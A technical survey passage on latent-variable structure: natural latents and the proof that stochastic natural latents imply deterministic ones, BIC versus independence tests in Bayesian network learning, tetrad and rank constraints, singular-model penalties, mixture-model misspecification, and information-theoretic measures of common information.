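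The way we divide the data into observables therefore matters. Suppose we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant over individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell instead treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, and each half gives roughly the same estimate of the bias.

Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some division into observables, and a different division can remove a concept. In the noiseless example, each token consists of a topic bit and a bit for the choice between two words. If Alice takes two tokens as the observables, the topic is a natural latent. If Bob instead puts both topic bits in one observable and both choice bits in the other, the observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in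 mind observables that are separated in space or time. This convention is sensible for physical systems, but it is less obvious how to apply it to questionnaires or neural network activations.

### When predictions agree only approximately

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies this as a weakness. Suppose Alice expects two independent strings of 100,000 random bits. Bob expects the same, except that with probability 0.001 the second string will be a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's code wastes only 0.0014 bits on each pair of strings, so it would take a very long time to tell from the data that Bob is wrong. But Alice's natural latent is a constant, while Bob has an approximate natural latent that equals the common string if the two match and is blank otherwise. Bob's latent has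 an entropy of 100 bits, and only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it remain once either string is known.

So two models can be almost equally good codes for Alice's data and still have very different natural latents. The example depends on a rare event that carries a huge amount of information, and the latents may differ less in models without such events. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* offers a partial remedy: if a latent stays natural over a mixture of distributions when the mixture's weights change, it is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. That work was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

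### Latents that contain noise

Redundancy as defined so far excludes any latent that contains random noise. If we combine the topic of a text with an unrelated roll of a die, the result still mediates between the tokens, but no token reveals the roll. A looser definition of redundancy tolerates this. It requires only that, for somebody who knows one observable, the other adds almost nothing about the latent:

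I(L;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(L;X1|X2) ≤ ε

A latent that mediates and meets this looser condition is a stochastic natural latent. A latent that meets the original definition, which uses H(L|X1) and H(L|X2), is a deterministic natural latent. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic.

The looser, stochastic definition is useful for latents like the exact bias of Carol's coin, which has infinitely many digits that no finite batch of flips can fully determine. We could round the bias, but coarse rounding leaves more dependence between the batches, and fine rounding leaves more doubt about the rounded value. The stochastic definition lets us use the exact bias, but the redundancy errors still don't vanish. However large the batches are, a second one doubles the number of flips, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The bias is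 a good natural latent only in that these errors become small relative to the information the batches share, which grows with batch size.

Wentworth and Lorell write in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) that stochastic natural latents are also easier to look for in data, because one can search for triples of variables in which each mediates between the other two. But stochastic latents come with a weaker guarantee, because two agents' latents may contain different noise, and then neither is a function of the other. An early version of the *Natural Latents* paper used the stochastic definition, and Wentworth and Lorell later complained of an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything throughout the paper".

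They therefore wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger. This is easy in the exact case. The joint probabilities can be written in a grid, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the nonzero entries form blocks that share no rows or columns, and X1 and X2 are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. *$500 Bounty Problem* describes an approximate case that looks equally easy. In that case, the first bit of a latent contains most of what matters and the later bits are mostly random, so dropping them loses little.

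### The flawed proof and its replacement

The August 2025 post announced a general proof. Its first step was resampling, which replaces the latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given X1. The new latent depends on X1 alone, so one of the redundancy conditions holds exactly. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that the error on the other redundancy condition grows by at most a factor of nine. The rest of the proof improved the resampled latent as far as possible, then merged those of its values that gave X1 the same distribution.

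In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen report finding the flaw in the resampling proof after about 20 hours of working through it. The proof scaled all the errors down together until they were small enough for a second-order approximation, but that approximation is valid only if the two probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1. The scaling multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, so it didn't change their ratio. Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample had a ratio of errors above 10, and later ones showed that this ratio has no upper limit, so the factor of nine was false. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own numerical tests but dismissed them as rounding errors. The main claim, that a comparable deterministic latent exists, remained open.

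Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* offered a partial repair in October 2025. Lorell proved that resampling is safe if errors are measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Under this measure, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original three. Lorell was unsure whether this was the right measure. One reader objected that the original measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a clear meaning as the extra code length from compressing data with the wrong distribution. With the new measure, the errors would no longer be code lengths.

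*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that the trivial latents limit how badly the best deterministic latent can do. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), and copying one observable gives H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1), so the best deterministic latent has a total error of at most the smallest of these. For the noisy tokens, the smallest is 0.47 bits, from a copy. The symmetric topic, under the stochastic definition, has a total error of 0.34 bits, which is smaller by a factor of about 1.4. Harwood and Gillen looked for evidence on the main claim by searching numerically over pairs of binary observables, and found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches with three values per observable mostly peaked around 1.79, but were less reliable because the optimizer often stopped at latents that weren't the best available.

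The trivial latents don't account for every case. A reader gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but the constant and a copy of either string each have an error of k bits.

In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* proved the main claim, using language models to produce the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Another researcher connected the proof to a formal statement of the conjecture that they had written beforehand, so Lean is unlikely to have checked the wrong statement. Contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of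 observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

The theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors only a constant factor larger. The noisy tokens provide a counterexample. Take a latent that copies the first token with probability λ and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy errors add up to only 0.47λ bits, and it leaves slightly less dependence than a constant would. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well therefore can't be constant, and for these tokens every nonconstant deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits. The ratio is at least 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The theorem avoids this problem by adding up all three errors,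 so a deterministic latent can do worse on mediation if it does better on redundancy.

The theorem settles the question in principle, but its factor of 96 is too large to help in ordinary cases. The stochastic errors of the coin's bias add up to about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below about 96 bits. For two batches of 1,000 flips, a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. If the best factor is close to 2, as Lorell expects, the bound would be about 2 bits, which a constant latent can't meet.

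## Do scoring methods and independence tests learn the same structure?

Description length and conditional independence are much more closely related when there is no latent to find. Statisticians usually learn a Bayesian network from data in one of two ways. Scoring methods score candidate networks, for example by BIC, and search for the best one. Constraint-based methods test which variables are independent given which others, and draw arrows to match. If every variable is observed, both approaches use the same basic calculations.

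### One calculation with two names

In *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, Cowell (2001) calls the division between scoring methods and independence tests "largely a myth". The argument assumes complete data and a fixed order of the variables. Arrows can run only from earlier variables to later ones, so learning the network means choosing each variable's parents.

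Suppose Y already has the parents Z, and we are considering X as another parent. Somebody who uses tests wants to know whether X and Y are independent given Z, and computes

Î(X;Y|Z) = Σ p̂(x, y, z) log [p̂(y|x, z) / p̂(y|z)]

where p̂ stands for the frequencies in the data. This is the estimated mutual information between X and Y that remains once Z is known. It is zero exactly when the frequencies show conditional independence.

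A scoring method compares how well the two networks fit. A network's log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each variable given its parents, so a new arrow from X to Y changes only Y's term. An observation (x, y, z) contributes log p̂(y|x, z) to that term if the arrow is present and log p̂(y|z) if it is absent. The average difference per observation is the expression above, so with N observations the arrow improves the log-likelihood by exactly N × Î(X;Y|Z).

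The estimated conditional mutual information, Î, is almost never exactly zero in a finite sample, so both approaches need a threshold. If the arrow adds k parameters, the standard test compares 2N × Î, measured with natural logarithms, with a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which it approximately follows when X and Y are independent given Z. BIC adds the arrow if N × Î exceeds (k/2) log N.

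With two binary variables and 1,000 samples, an arrow between the variables adds one parameter, so BIC adds it only if the fit improves by more than ½ log₂ 1,000, or 4.98 bits. The estimated mutual information must exceed about 0.005 bits per sample. In the independence test, this threshold is a chi-squared value of ln 1,000 = 6.9 with one degree of freedom, or p = 0.009. For two noisy tokens that each fall on the animal side exactly half the time, BIC adds the arrow if the tokens agree in at least 542 of 1,000 pairs.

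Choosing by BIC is therefore the same as testing at a significance level that depends on the sample size and the number of added parameters. For one added parameter, the level is 0.03 for 100 samples, 0.009 for 1,000 and 0.0002 for a million. If Y already has one binary parent, a second one adds two parameters, and the level is exactly 1/N. Akaike's information criterion, an older score with a constant penalty per parameter, corresponds to p = 0.16 for a single parameter at every sample size. Testing at a fixed 5% level accepts one false arrow in twenty however large the sample, whereas with BIC the rate of false arrows falls to zero as the sample grows.

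Cowell extends the argument to marginal likelihoods. If the priors for different variables' parameters are independent, the Bayes factor comparing the networks with and without the arrow equals the Bayes factor comparing dependence and independence of X and Y given Z.

The equivalence covers a single decision, so two programs can make the same comparisons in a different order and end with different networks. If the order of the variables is not fixed, a program can also consider reversing an arrow, which changes the parents of two variables at once. A score adds up the two changes, but each can be tested separately, so the two approaches match only if the tests are combined into one.

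### Arrows that data cannot orient

Without a fixed variable order, different networks can assert the same conditional independences. For example, an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X both allow every joint distribution of X and Y. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, argue that data should not help to discriminate between such networks. A score that always gives them the same value is called score equivalent. BIC is score equivalent for networks without latent variables, because equivalent networks have the same maximum likelihood and the same number of parameters.

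A marginal likelihood can fail this requirement if we choose the priors carelessly. Suppose we give every unknown probability a uniform prior and observe two cases, (X, Y) = (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the arrow runs from X to Y, the probability of the data is 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18. If it runs from Y to X, the probability is 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. This difference comes entirely from the priors. We can remove it by deriving all the priors from one imaginary sample. With four imaginary cases, one for each combination of X and Y, the probability is 1/20 in both directions.

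Heckerman and colleagues prove that, under a few further assumptions, only priors of this kind give equivalent networks equal scores. They also point out the disadvantage that the user has to state a single imaginary sample size for the whole network, even if the user knows far more about one part than another.

### Greedy search

The number of possible networks grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so programs search without checking them all. Greedy equivalence search starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most. When no addition raises the score, it deletes arrows one at a time until no deletion does. At each step it treats equivalent networks as one.

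A greedy search can stop at a network that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (Chickering, 2002) proved that, in the limit of large samples, the greedy search it analyzes ends at a network with exactly the independences of the true distribution, provided that such a network exists over the variables. The proof confirmed Christopher Meek's conjecture that if network B can represent every distribution that network A can, then A can be turned into B by adding arrows one at a time and reversing arrows in ways that don't change what the network can represent. The search's deletion phase can follow these steps in reverse.

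The score also has to be locally consistent: with enough data, adding an arrow raises the score if it removes a false independence and lowers the score if the independence is true. This is the large-sample form of Cowell's equivalence. A greedy search with BIC in effect runs an independence test at every step. Chickering (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Greedy Equivalence Search*, later showed that if no variable has more than k parents, the search can use scores that condition on at most k variables, which helps with finite samples.

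The search can fail if a variable depends on others only jointly. Suppose that X and Y are fair coin flips and that Z records whether they match. Every pair is independent, so adding one arrow to an empty network doesn't raise the score, and a search that starts there stays there. Chickering and Meek (2002), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, rule out such cases by assuming composition, which means that a variable that depends on a set must depend on at least one member of it.

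Assuming composition, they obtain a weaker guarantee that still holds when some variables are hidden. The search ends at a network over the observed variables that can represent the true distribution, and no smaller special case of that network can. This may not be the network with the fewest parameters. In one of their experiments, the data came from five variables, one of them hidden, and two networks over the other four met the condition, one with 18 parameters and one with 20. When the search found one of these two, it was the smaller one about three quarters of the time, and this fraction stayed roughly constant from 10 samples to 655,360. Neither network contains the hidden variable, because the search can only draw arrows between the variables it is given.

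### What a hidden topic leaves behind

Suppose that a text has four noisy tokens and nobody observes its topic. Every pair of tokens is dependent, even given one or both of the others, because noisy tokens never fully reveal the topic. An independence-testing method and a greedy search therefore both connect every pair, which takes six arrows and 15 parameters. The network with a topic has four arrows and 9 parameters. It contains all the independences that matter, but each is conditional on the topic, which is missing from the data.

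Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, look for other traces of the latent. Suppose that four test scores have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with a latent ability and are independent given it. In a linear model, the correlation between two scores is then the product of their correlations with the ability, so ρ12 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If we split the four scores into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs, every split gives the same product:

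ρ12 ρ34 = ρ13 ρ24 = ρ14 ρ23 = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30

These equations are tetrad constraints. They also hold for yes-or-no items with a two-class latent, with covariances in place of correlations.

Now suppose that scores 1 and 2 measure one ability, scores 3 and 4 measure another, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. Every correlation between the two groups is halved. The products ρ13 ρ24 and ρ14 ρ23 both fall to 0.076, while ρ12 ρ34 is still 0.30. The first two products are still equal to each other but not to the third, which shows that scores 1 and 2 belong together, as do 3 and 4. Silva and colleagues use such patterns to sort observables into groups that each share one latent, then look for the arrows among the latents. They assume linear relationships, observables that never cause latents, and no exact cancellations between paths. Under these assumptions, the method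 converges to correct information as the sample grows, and in their simulations it recovered the structure more accurately than factor analysis. They offer it as a rebuttal to the suspicion, expressed in a 1999 textbook, that models of relationships between latents had reached "the limits of scientific usefulness".

A tetrad constraint is a special case of a rank constraint. The difference ρ13 ρ24 − ρ14 ρ23 is the determinant of the two-by-two table of correlations of scores 1 and 2 with scores 3 and 4. When the determinant is zero, the rows are proportional, so the table has rank 1. More generally, if k latents mediate between two groups of observables in a linear model, the table of observed correlations between the groups has rank at most k.

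These constraints often leave several explanations open. Silva and colleagues give a case with four observables and two latents in which standard algorithms can't distinguish the true model from simpler ones. Two of the simpler models have a single latent, one with an arrow between the first two observables and the other with an arrow between the last two. The single latent corresponds to a different true latent in each. FindHidden, an earlier program that adds latents to a network to improve its score, returns one of these models without reporting the others. The model's score is as good as any available, but the researcher doesn't learn which latent the program has found.

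### Trees of latents

The ambiguity is smaller if the variables form a tree, in which exactly one path connects any two of them. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010) presents algorithms that recover such trees, with guarantees about the number of samples they need. The algorithms use an information distance, which for normally distributed variables is d_ij = −log |ρ_ij|, where ρ_ij is the correlation between variables i and j. These distances add along a path in a tree because the correlations multiply.

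In the example with two abilities, using base-2 logarithms, score 1 is 0.15 from its ability, the abilities are 1 apart, and score 3 is 0.51 from its own ability, so the distance between scores 1 and 3 is the total, 1.67. To find out whether scores 1 and 2 share a parent, the algorithm compares their distances to every other score. Score 1 is 0.17 closer than score 2 to both score 3 and score 4, so scores 1 and 2 are siblings. Scores 1 and 3 are not siblings, because their distances differ by −1.36 to score 2 and +0.64 to score 4. The equality for scores 1 and 2 is a tetrad constraint with logarithms taken on both sides.

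After grouping siblings, the algorithm gives them a latent parent, computes its distances to the other nodes, and repeats the procedure one level up. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016) reports accurate models from noisy biological data. *Guaranteed Scalable Learning of Latent Tree Models* (2014) speeds up the method by first linking the closest observed variables into a spanning tree and then working on each neighborhood in parallel.

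Every latent in such a tree is a mediator, since the branches that meet at it are independent given its value. But a tree allows only one path between any two variables, and real items often measure several things. In 2022, Huang and colleagues introduced hierarchical models in which several latents can share the same observables and some latents can have only other latents as children. Their method finds these structures with tests of rank.

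### When does a latent pay for itself?

A network with a latent topic scores better than one without it only if the latent saves more bits than it adds. For n yes-or-no items, a model with a two-class latent has 2n + 1 parameters, with one probability per item in each class and one for the size of the first class. An unrestricted distribution over the items has 2ⁿ − 1. When both fit equally well, the latent model's BIC score is better by ½ log₂ N bits for every parameter saved, where N is the sample size.

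| Items | Parameters with a two-class latent | Parameters without restrictions | Saving at 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 30 bits |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 100 bits |
| 6 | 13 | 63 | 249 bits |

With three items, the latent model has seven parameters, as many as the unrestricted distribution, so the latent saves nothing. With four items it saves six parameters, and a model with a mediator begins to score better on BIC than one with many arrows among the observables.

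Tetrad constraints also begin at four observables, for the same reason. Four normally distributed observables have ten variances and covariances, while a model with a single latent has eight parameters, one link and one noise variance for each observable. The single-latent model therefore saves two parameters, and each corresponds to an independent tetrad equation that the observables have to satisfy. Only two of the three tetrad equations are independent, because any two imply the third. Three observables have six variances and covariances and the model has six parameters, so there is nothing to test.

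The saving also means that BIC keeps the latent despite some loss of fit. With four items and 1,000 samples, BIC rejects the latent only when the loss exceeds 30 bits, or 0.03 bits per text. This is equivalent to a chi-squared test with six degrees of freedom and a rejection threshold of p = 0.0000002. A psychologist who tests local independence at the 5% level will therefore reject the two-class model at a much smaller misfit than one who uses BIC.

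If a two-class latent variable explains all the dependence among three items, the product of their three covariances can't be negative, so items 1 and 2 can't both rise with item 3 while falling with each other. This inequality rules out some distributions without lowering the number of parameters, so BIC doesn't account for it.

A third item also removes an ambiguity that remains with only two. Rusakov and Geiger (2005), in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, note that if at least three items depend on the class, the likelihood has only two peaks, which differ in the order of the classes. So if we already know there are two topics, a third noisy token would determine how often each token is wrong.

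### Singular models

The row for two items shows that the raw number of parameters can mislead. The latent model has five parameters, but the distributions it can produce are described by only three numbers, so two of the parameters are redundant. In *Asymptotic Model Selection for Directed Networks with Hidden Variables*, Geiger and colleagues proposed replacing the raw count with the number of independent directions in which the parameters can move the distribution of the observables. This number is the rank of the Jacobian matrix, which contains the derivatives of the observables' probabilities with respect to the parameters.

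Even this count fails at some parameter values. Suppose four items are independent and we fit the two-class model anyway. The model can reproduce them with two identical classes of any size, or with an empty second class whose four probabilities can take any values. The best-fitting parameters then form a set of intersecting surfaces, so the Laplace approximation behind BIC, which requires a single peak, doesn't apply. Models in which this happens are called singular.

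Rusakov and Geiger computed the correct penalties with a method that Sumio Watanabe had introduced in 2001. Watanabe's theorem says that the log marginal likelihood falls below the best fit by

λ log N − (m − 1) log log N

plus a bounded remainder. The number λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as we demand a closer fit, and m is a whole number that is usually 1. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a singular model it is smaller, because a flat surface of good fits has more volume around it than a point. For example, Rusakov and Geiger analyze a function of three parameters that reaches its minimum along all three axes. Its λ is 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

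For the two-class model with at least three items, the penalty takes one of three values:

| Items that really depend on the class | Penalty | Four items, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | (2n + 1)/2 × log N | 45 bits |
| Two | (2n − 1)/2 × log N | 35 bits |
| None | (n + 1)/2 × log N | 25 bits |

BIC penalizes the latent by 45 bits in every case, which is about 20 bits too many when the items are independent. The rank of the Jacobian at the best fit gives the right answer when two items are dependent but the wrong answer when none are.

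How much this matters depends on the comparison. If the items are independent, the model without a latent needs 20 bits for its four parameters, which is still less than the corrected 25 for the model with one, so BIC chooses correctly. Rusakov and Geiger construct a case with six items in which BIC chooses wrongly. Neither candidate can represent the true distribution, and both fit equally well, so BIC favors the one with fewer parameters even though the other has the higher marginal likelihood. The example proves that this error is possible, but exact ties in fit are rare, so it doesn't show that the error is common.

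A correct penalty also has to be computable from the data. The penalties in the table vary with how many items really depend on the class, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, call this a paradox of circular reasoning and propose an extension of BIC that avoids it. Their examples include choosing the number of mixture components and the number of factors. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, reply that the method needs the values of λ and m in advance, which are known for only some models.

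### Scores that search for latents

Recent work has restored much of the agreement between scores and tests by considering constraints beyond conditional independence. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) study linear models with normally distributed noise. They choose the network with the fewest degrees of freedom among those that can generate the observed covariances, counting only parameters that affect the observed variables. They prove that, in the limit of large samples, this network imposes the same equations on the covariances as the true one, including conditional independences, tetrads and higher rank constraints. The proof assumes that the true distribution satisfies no equation by coincidence. When every variable is observed, networks share these equations exactly when they share the same conditional independences,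 so the theorem includes the familiar large-sample result as a special case.

A network can match every equation and still not be the true one. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, point out that infinitely many networks impose the same equations, because one can always add another latent without changing them. For example, if X1 influences L and L influences X2, no data on X1 and X2 can reveal that L exists. Researchers therefore restrict the networks they consider. Ng and colleagues prove that if every observable has exactly one latent parent and every latent has at least three observable children, the network with the best score matches the true one, except possibly in the direction of some arrows.

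Counting degrees of freedom takes care when latents share children. If k latents have the same parents and the same children, and there are enough parents or children, we can rotate the latents into one another without changing the distribution of the observables, as with verbal and arithmetical ability. Ng and colleagues show that this makes at least k(k − 1)/2 parameters redundant. One of their example networks appears to have 46 degrees of freedom but has 44. Their rule gives a proven upper limit on the degrees of freedom for hierarchical models. After checking 10,000 examples, they conjecture that the rule is exact for networks in a standard reduced form.

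Ng and colleagues used BIC in their experiments, although they acknowledge that its usual justification may not apply to latent variables. They were surprised by how well it performed and leave the explanation to future work.

Dong and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy one, because a model with 10 observables allows more than 300 million networks. Their program starts with half as many latents as observables and connects each latent to everything. It then deletes arrows as long as the fit stays about as good. They prove this finds the right network, up to equivalence, if the latents fall into groups and each group has at least twice as many observables of its own as it has latents.

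The greedy search scored higher than three constraint-based programs on simulated networks that averaged 20 variables, five of them latent. The score was F1, which is 1 if a program finds every link and adds no false ones. With 100 samples, the greedy search scored 0.60 and the others scored 0.55, 0.33 and 0.27. With 1,000 samples, it scored 0.82 and the best of the others scored 0.76. It also scored highest when the noise wasn't normally distributed and when the relationships were mildly nonlinear.

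A gap of this size may seem odd given Cowell's equivalence, but Dong and colleagues suggest that error propagation explains it. A constraint-based program builds the network from a long series of tests, each with limited power in a small sample, and an early mistake affects later ones. A scoring method evaluates the whole network each time. The two approaches can therefore have the same true structure as their target but differ in how often they find it.

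Dong and colleagues also ran their program on 25 questions from a Big Five personality test with 19,719 respondents. Without information about which questions belonged together, it linked every question to the trait it was written to measure, much as CorEx had grouped the statements in another personality dataset. But it linked some questions to several traits. For example, "I feel comfortable around people" depended on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its network fit the data better than the standard five-trait model on all three measures. A fair comparison would need new respondents, because the program chose its network for its fit to these answers, while psychologists had specified the standard model beforehand.

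### Too many classes

All these guarantees assume that the true distribution belongs to the family under consideration. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied what happens when it lies slightly outside that family. A mixture model sorts observations into an unknown number of components and assumes a shape for each, usually a bell curve. Biologists use such models to estimate how many cell types a tissue contains. As the data grow, Bayesian inference finds the true number of components if the assumed shape is exactly right, but Cai and colleagues prove that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero.

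The proof first shows that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures that closely match the true distribution. It then shows that a mixture with a fixed number of bell curves can match a different shape only up to some limit of accuracy, so the posterior probability of any fixed number falls toward zero. For example, a single skewed cell type looks like two bell curves in a moderate sample and like more in a larger one. The theorem requires that mixtures of the assumed shape can approximate the truth as closely as we like, along with mild technical conditions that normal distributions satisfy. Cai and colleagues tested gene expression data from mouse brain cells and from lung tissue. The estimated number of components kept rising as they included more of the data, although the posterior at each sample size seemed to leave little uncertainty.

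Setting a maximum number of components doesn't help, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the maximum. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already warned that this problem can arise even when a true number clearly exists. For example, a recording from several neurons comes from a definite number of cells, but nobody knows the exact shape of each cell's signals. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) says that such misspecification is common in practice and may always be present.

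Unlike the regression failure that Grünwald and van Ommen found, this one persists with more data and doesn't involve poor predictions. The mixture describes the observations more and more accurately, and only its number of classes is wrong as an answer to the biologist's question.

Latent class models of questionnaires have a milder version of this problem. With n yes-or-no items, one class for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of answers is always enough, so the number of classes is bounded, but it can still grow well past the number of traits. Suppose that a questionnaire has ten items and two real classes of people, and that each answer slightly influences the next. A third class could absorb some of this influence and save, say, 0.01 bits per person, but it would add 11 parameters. With 1,000 people, the saving is 10 bits and the BIC penalty for the extra parameters is 55 bits, so BIC selects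 two classes. Beyond about 7,000 people, the saving exceeds the penalty and BIC selects three. A sufficiently powerful test of local independence would also reject the two-class model, so both methods would lead a psychologist to infer a third class of people that doesn't exist.

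## How many bits does it take to make observations independent?

BIC includes a penalty for a latent variable's parameters, but a sender who transmits the latent also needs bits to encode its value in every text. Counting these bits gives a single equation that relates description length to conditional independence.

### An identity that joins the criteria

Suppose a sender transmits the latent L first and then encodes each observable separately, using L but ignoring the other observables. The average length is

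H(L) + Σ H(Xi|L)

Let X stand for all the observables together and TC(X|L) for the total correlation that remains given the latent. The sum then equals H(X|L) + TC(X|L). The joint entropy of the latent and the data is H(L) + H(X|L), which also equals H(X) + H(L|X). Therefore

H(L) + Σ H(Xi|L) = H(X) + H(L|X) + TC(X|L)

No code for the observables can average fewer than H(X) bits, so the other two terms are waste. H(L|X) is the number of bits used to encode details of the latent that the data don't determine, and TC(X|L) is the number of extra bits needed to encode the observables separately when they still depend on one another given the latent. Neither term can be negative, so the code averages H(X) bits exactly when the latent is a function of the data and also a mediator.

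For the three noiseless tokens, sending the topic first reduces the total from 6 bits to the minimum of 4. If the sender adds an unrelated coin flip to the topic, the tokens are still independent but the total rises to 5.

However, a copy of the first token also gives a total of 4 bits, with 2 for the copy, none for the first token and 1 for each of the others. A copy of the entire text gives the same total. With two noisy tokens, the copy even does better than the topic, which uses 0.127 bits more than necessary.

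Zero waste is therefore not enough to identify the topic. But in the noiseless example, the copy has an entropy of 2 bits and the topic has only 1, which suggests looking for the smallest mediator. Information theorists measure size in several ways, and which latent is smallest depends on the measure.

### What both observables determine

In 1973, Gács and Körner defined the common information of two observables as the entropy of the largest latent that each of them determines:

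K(X1;X2) = max H(L), where L = f(X1) = g(X2)

This constraint is the redundancy condition. Karakasis and Saad illustrate it with two perception systems that label the same objects at a road intersection. One labels an object "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Either system's label is enough to identify the object as a light vehicle, but only the second system's label can identify it as a sedan, so only "light vehicle" is common to both.

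To calculate K, we draw a point for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and connect two points if their values can occur together. A latent that both observables determine must have the same value at both ends of every connection, so the largest such latent is the label of the connected piece. For two noiseless tokens, the graph splits into an animal piece and a tool piece, each with probability 1/2, so K is 1 bit. For noisy tokens, the graph has a single piece, so K is 0.

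K depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how likely they are. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of two people who share a fair bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin flip replaces one person's copy. This lowers the mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.955, but it lowers K from 1 bit to 0.

### What a mediator has to contain

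Two years later, Wyner approached the problem from the other side and asked how little information about the observables a mediator can carry:

C(X1;X2) = min I(L;X1,X2), over all mediators L

For the noisy tokens, Wyner proved that the symmetric topic achieves the minimum, which is 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) = 0.873 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The topic's entropy is 1 bit, but Wyner's measure leaves out the 0.127 bits that the tokens don't determine. Bits-back coding recovers these same bits.

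Suppose a sender has to deliver the first token of every pair to one receiver and the second token to another, using a broadcast channel that reaches both and a private channel to each. Over many pairs, the three channels together can carry as little as the joint entropy, 1.469 bits per pair. Wyner's measure, C, is also the least the broadcast can carry at that total. Here C is 0.873 bits per pair, which leaves 0.298 bits for each private channel.

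Each receiver then gets 1.171 bits per pair, although its own token has an entropy of only 1 bit. If we instead forbid the sender to give either receiver more bits than its own token requires, the largest possible broadcast is K, according to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*. For the noisy tokens, K is 0, so the sender has to encode the tokens separately, at 2 bits per pair.

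Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014), in *Exact Common Information*, charge for the whole latent, including any part that the data don't determine. They imagine two people who have to produce X1 and X2 separately, with exactly the right joint probabilities. Both receive the same message L, and each can also flip private coins. Because they can't communicate, L has to be a mediator. The least entropy it can have is the common entropy:

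G(X1;X2) = min H(L), over all mediators L

The exact common information is the average length of the shortest such message. It exceeds the common entropy by less than one bit, because each message must be a whole number of bits long.

These measures always come in the same order:

K(X1;X2) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C(X1;X2) ≤ G(X1;X2)

If each observable determines a latent on its own, their mutual information is at least that latent's entropy, so K can't exceed the mutual information. A mediator has to carry all the information that one observable gives about the other, so C can't be less than the mutual information. No latent can carry more information about the observables than its own entropy, so C can't exceed G.

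All four measures are equal if the latent that achieves K is also a mediator, which happens exactly when a natural latent exists. Otherwise, K is strictly less than the mutual information and C is strictly greater. Wentworth and Lorell built on the theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent. The exact version for two observables appears as a step in an earlier proof by Kumar and colleagues.

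The tokens can determine a topic that doesn't explain all of their dependence. Suppose every token reveals its topic without error, but the second token repeats the first token's word 90% of the time and otherwise uses the topic's other word. The topic is still the largest latent that both tokens determine, so K is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1.531 bits. Wyner's measure is 1.873 bits because a mediator also has to explain the repeated words.

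### More than two observables

Adding observables never increases K, because every observable has to determine the latent, and never decreases Wyner's measure, because the latent has to make all the observables conditionally independent. Karakasis and Saad give an example with three observables, each containing two of three independent variables. If the variables are fair bits U, V and T, the observables are (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U). Any two observables share one bit, which is a natural latent for that pair.

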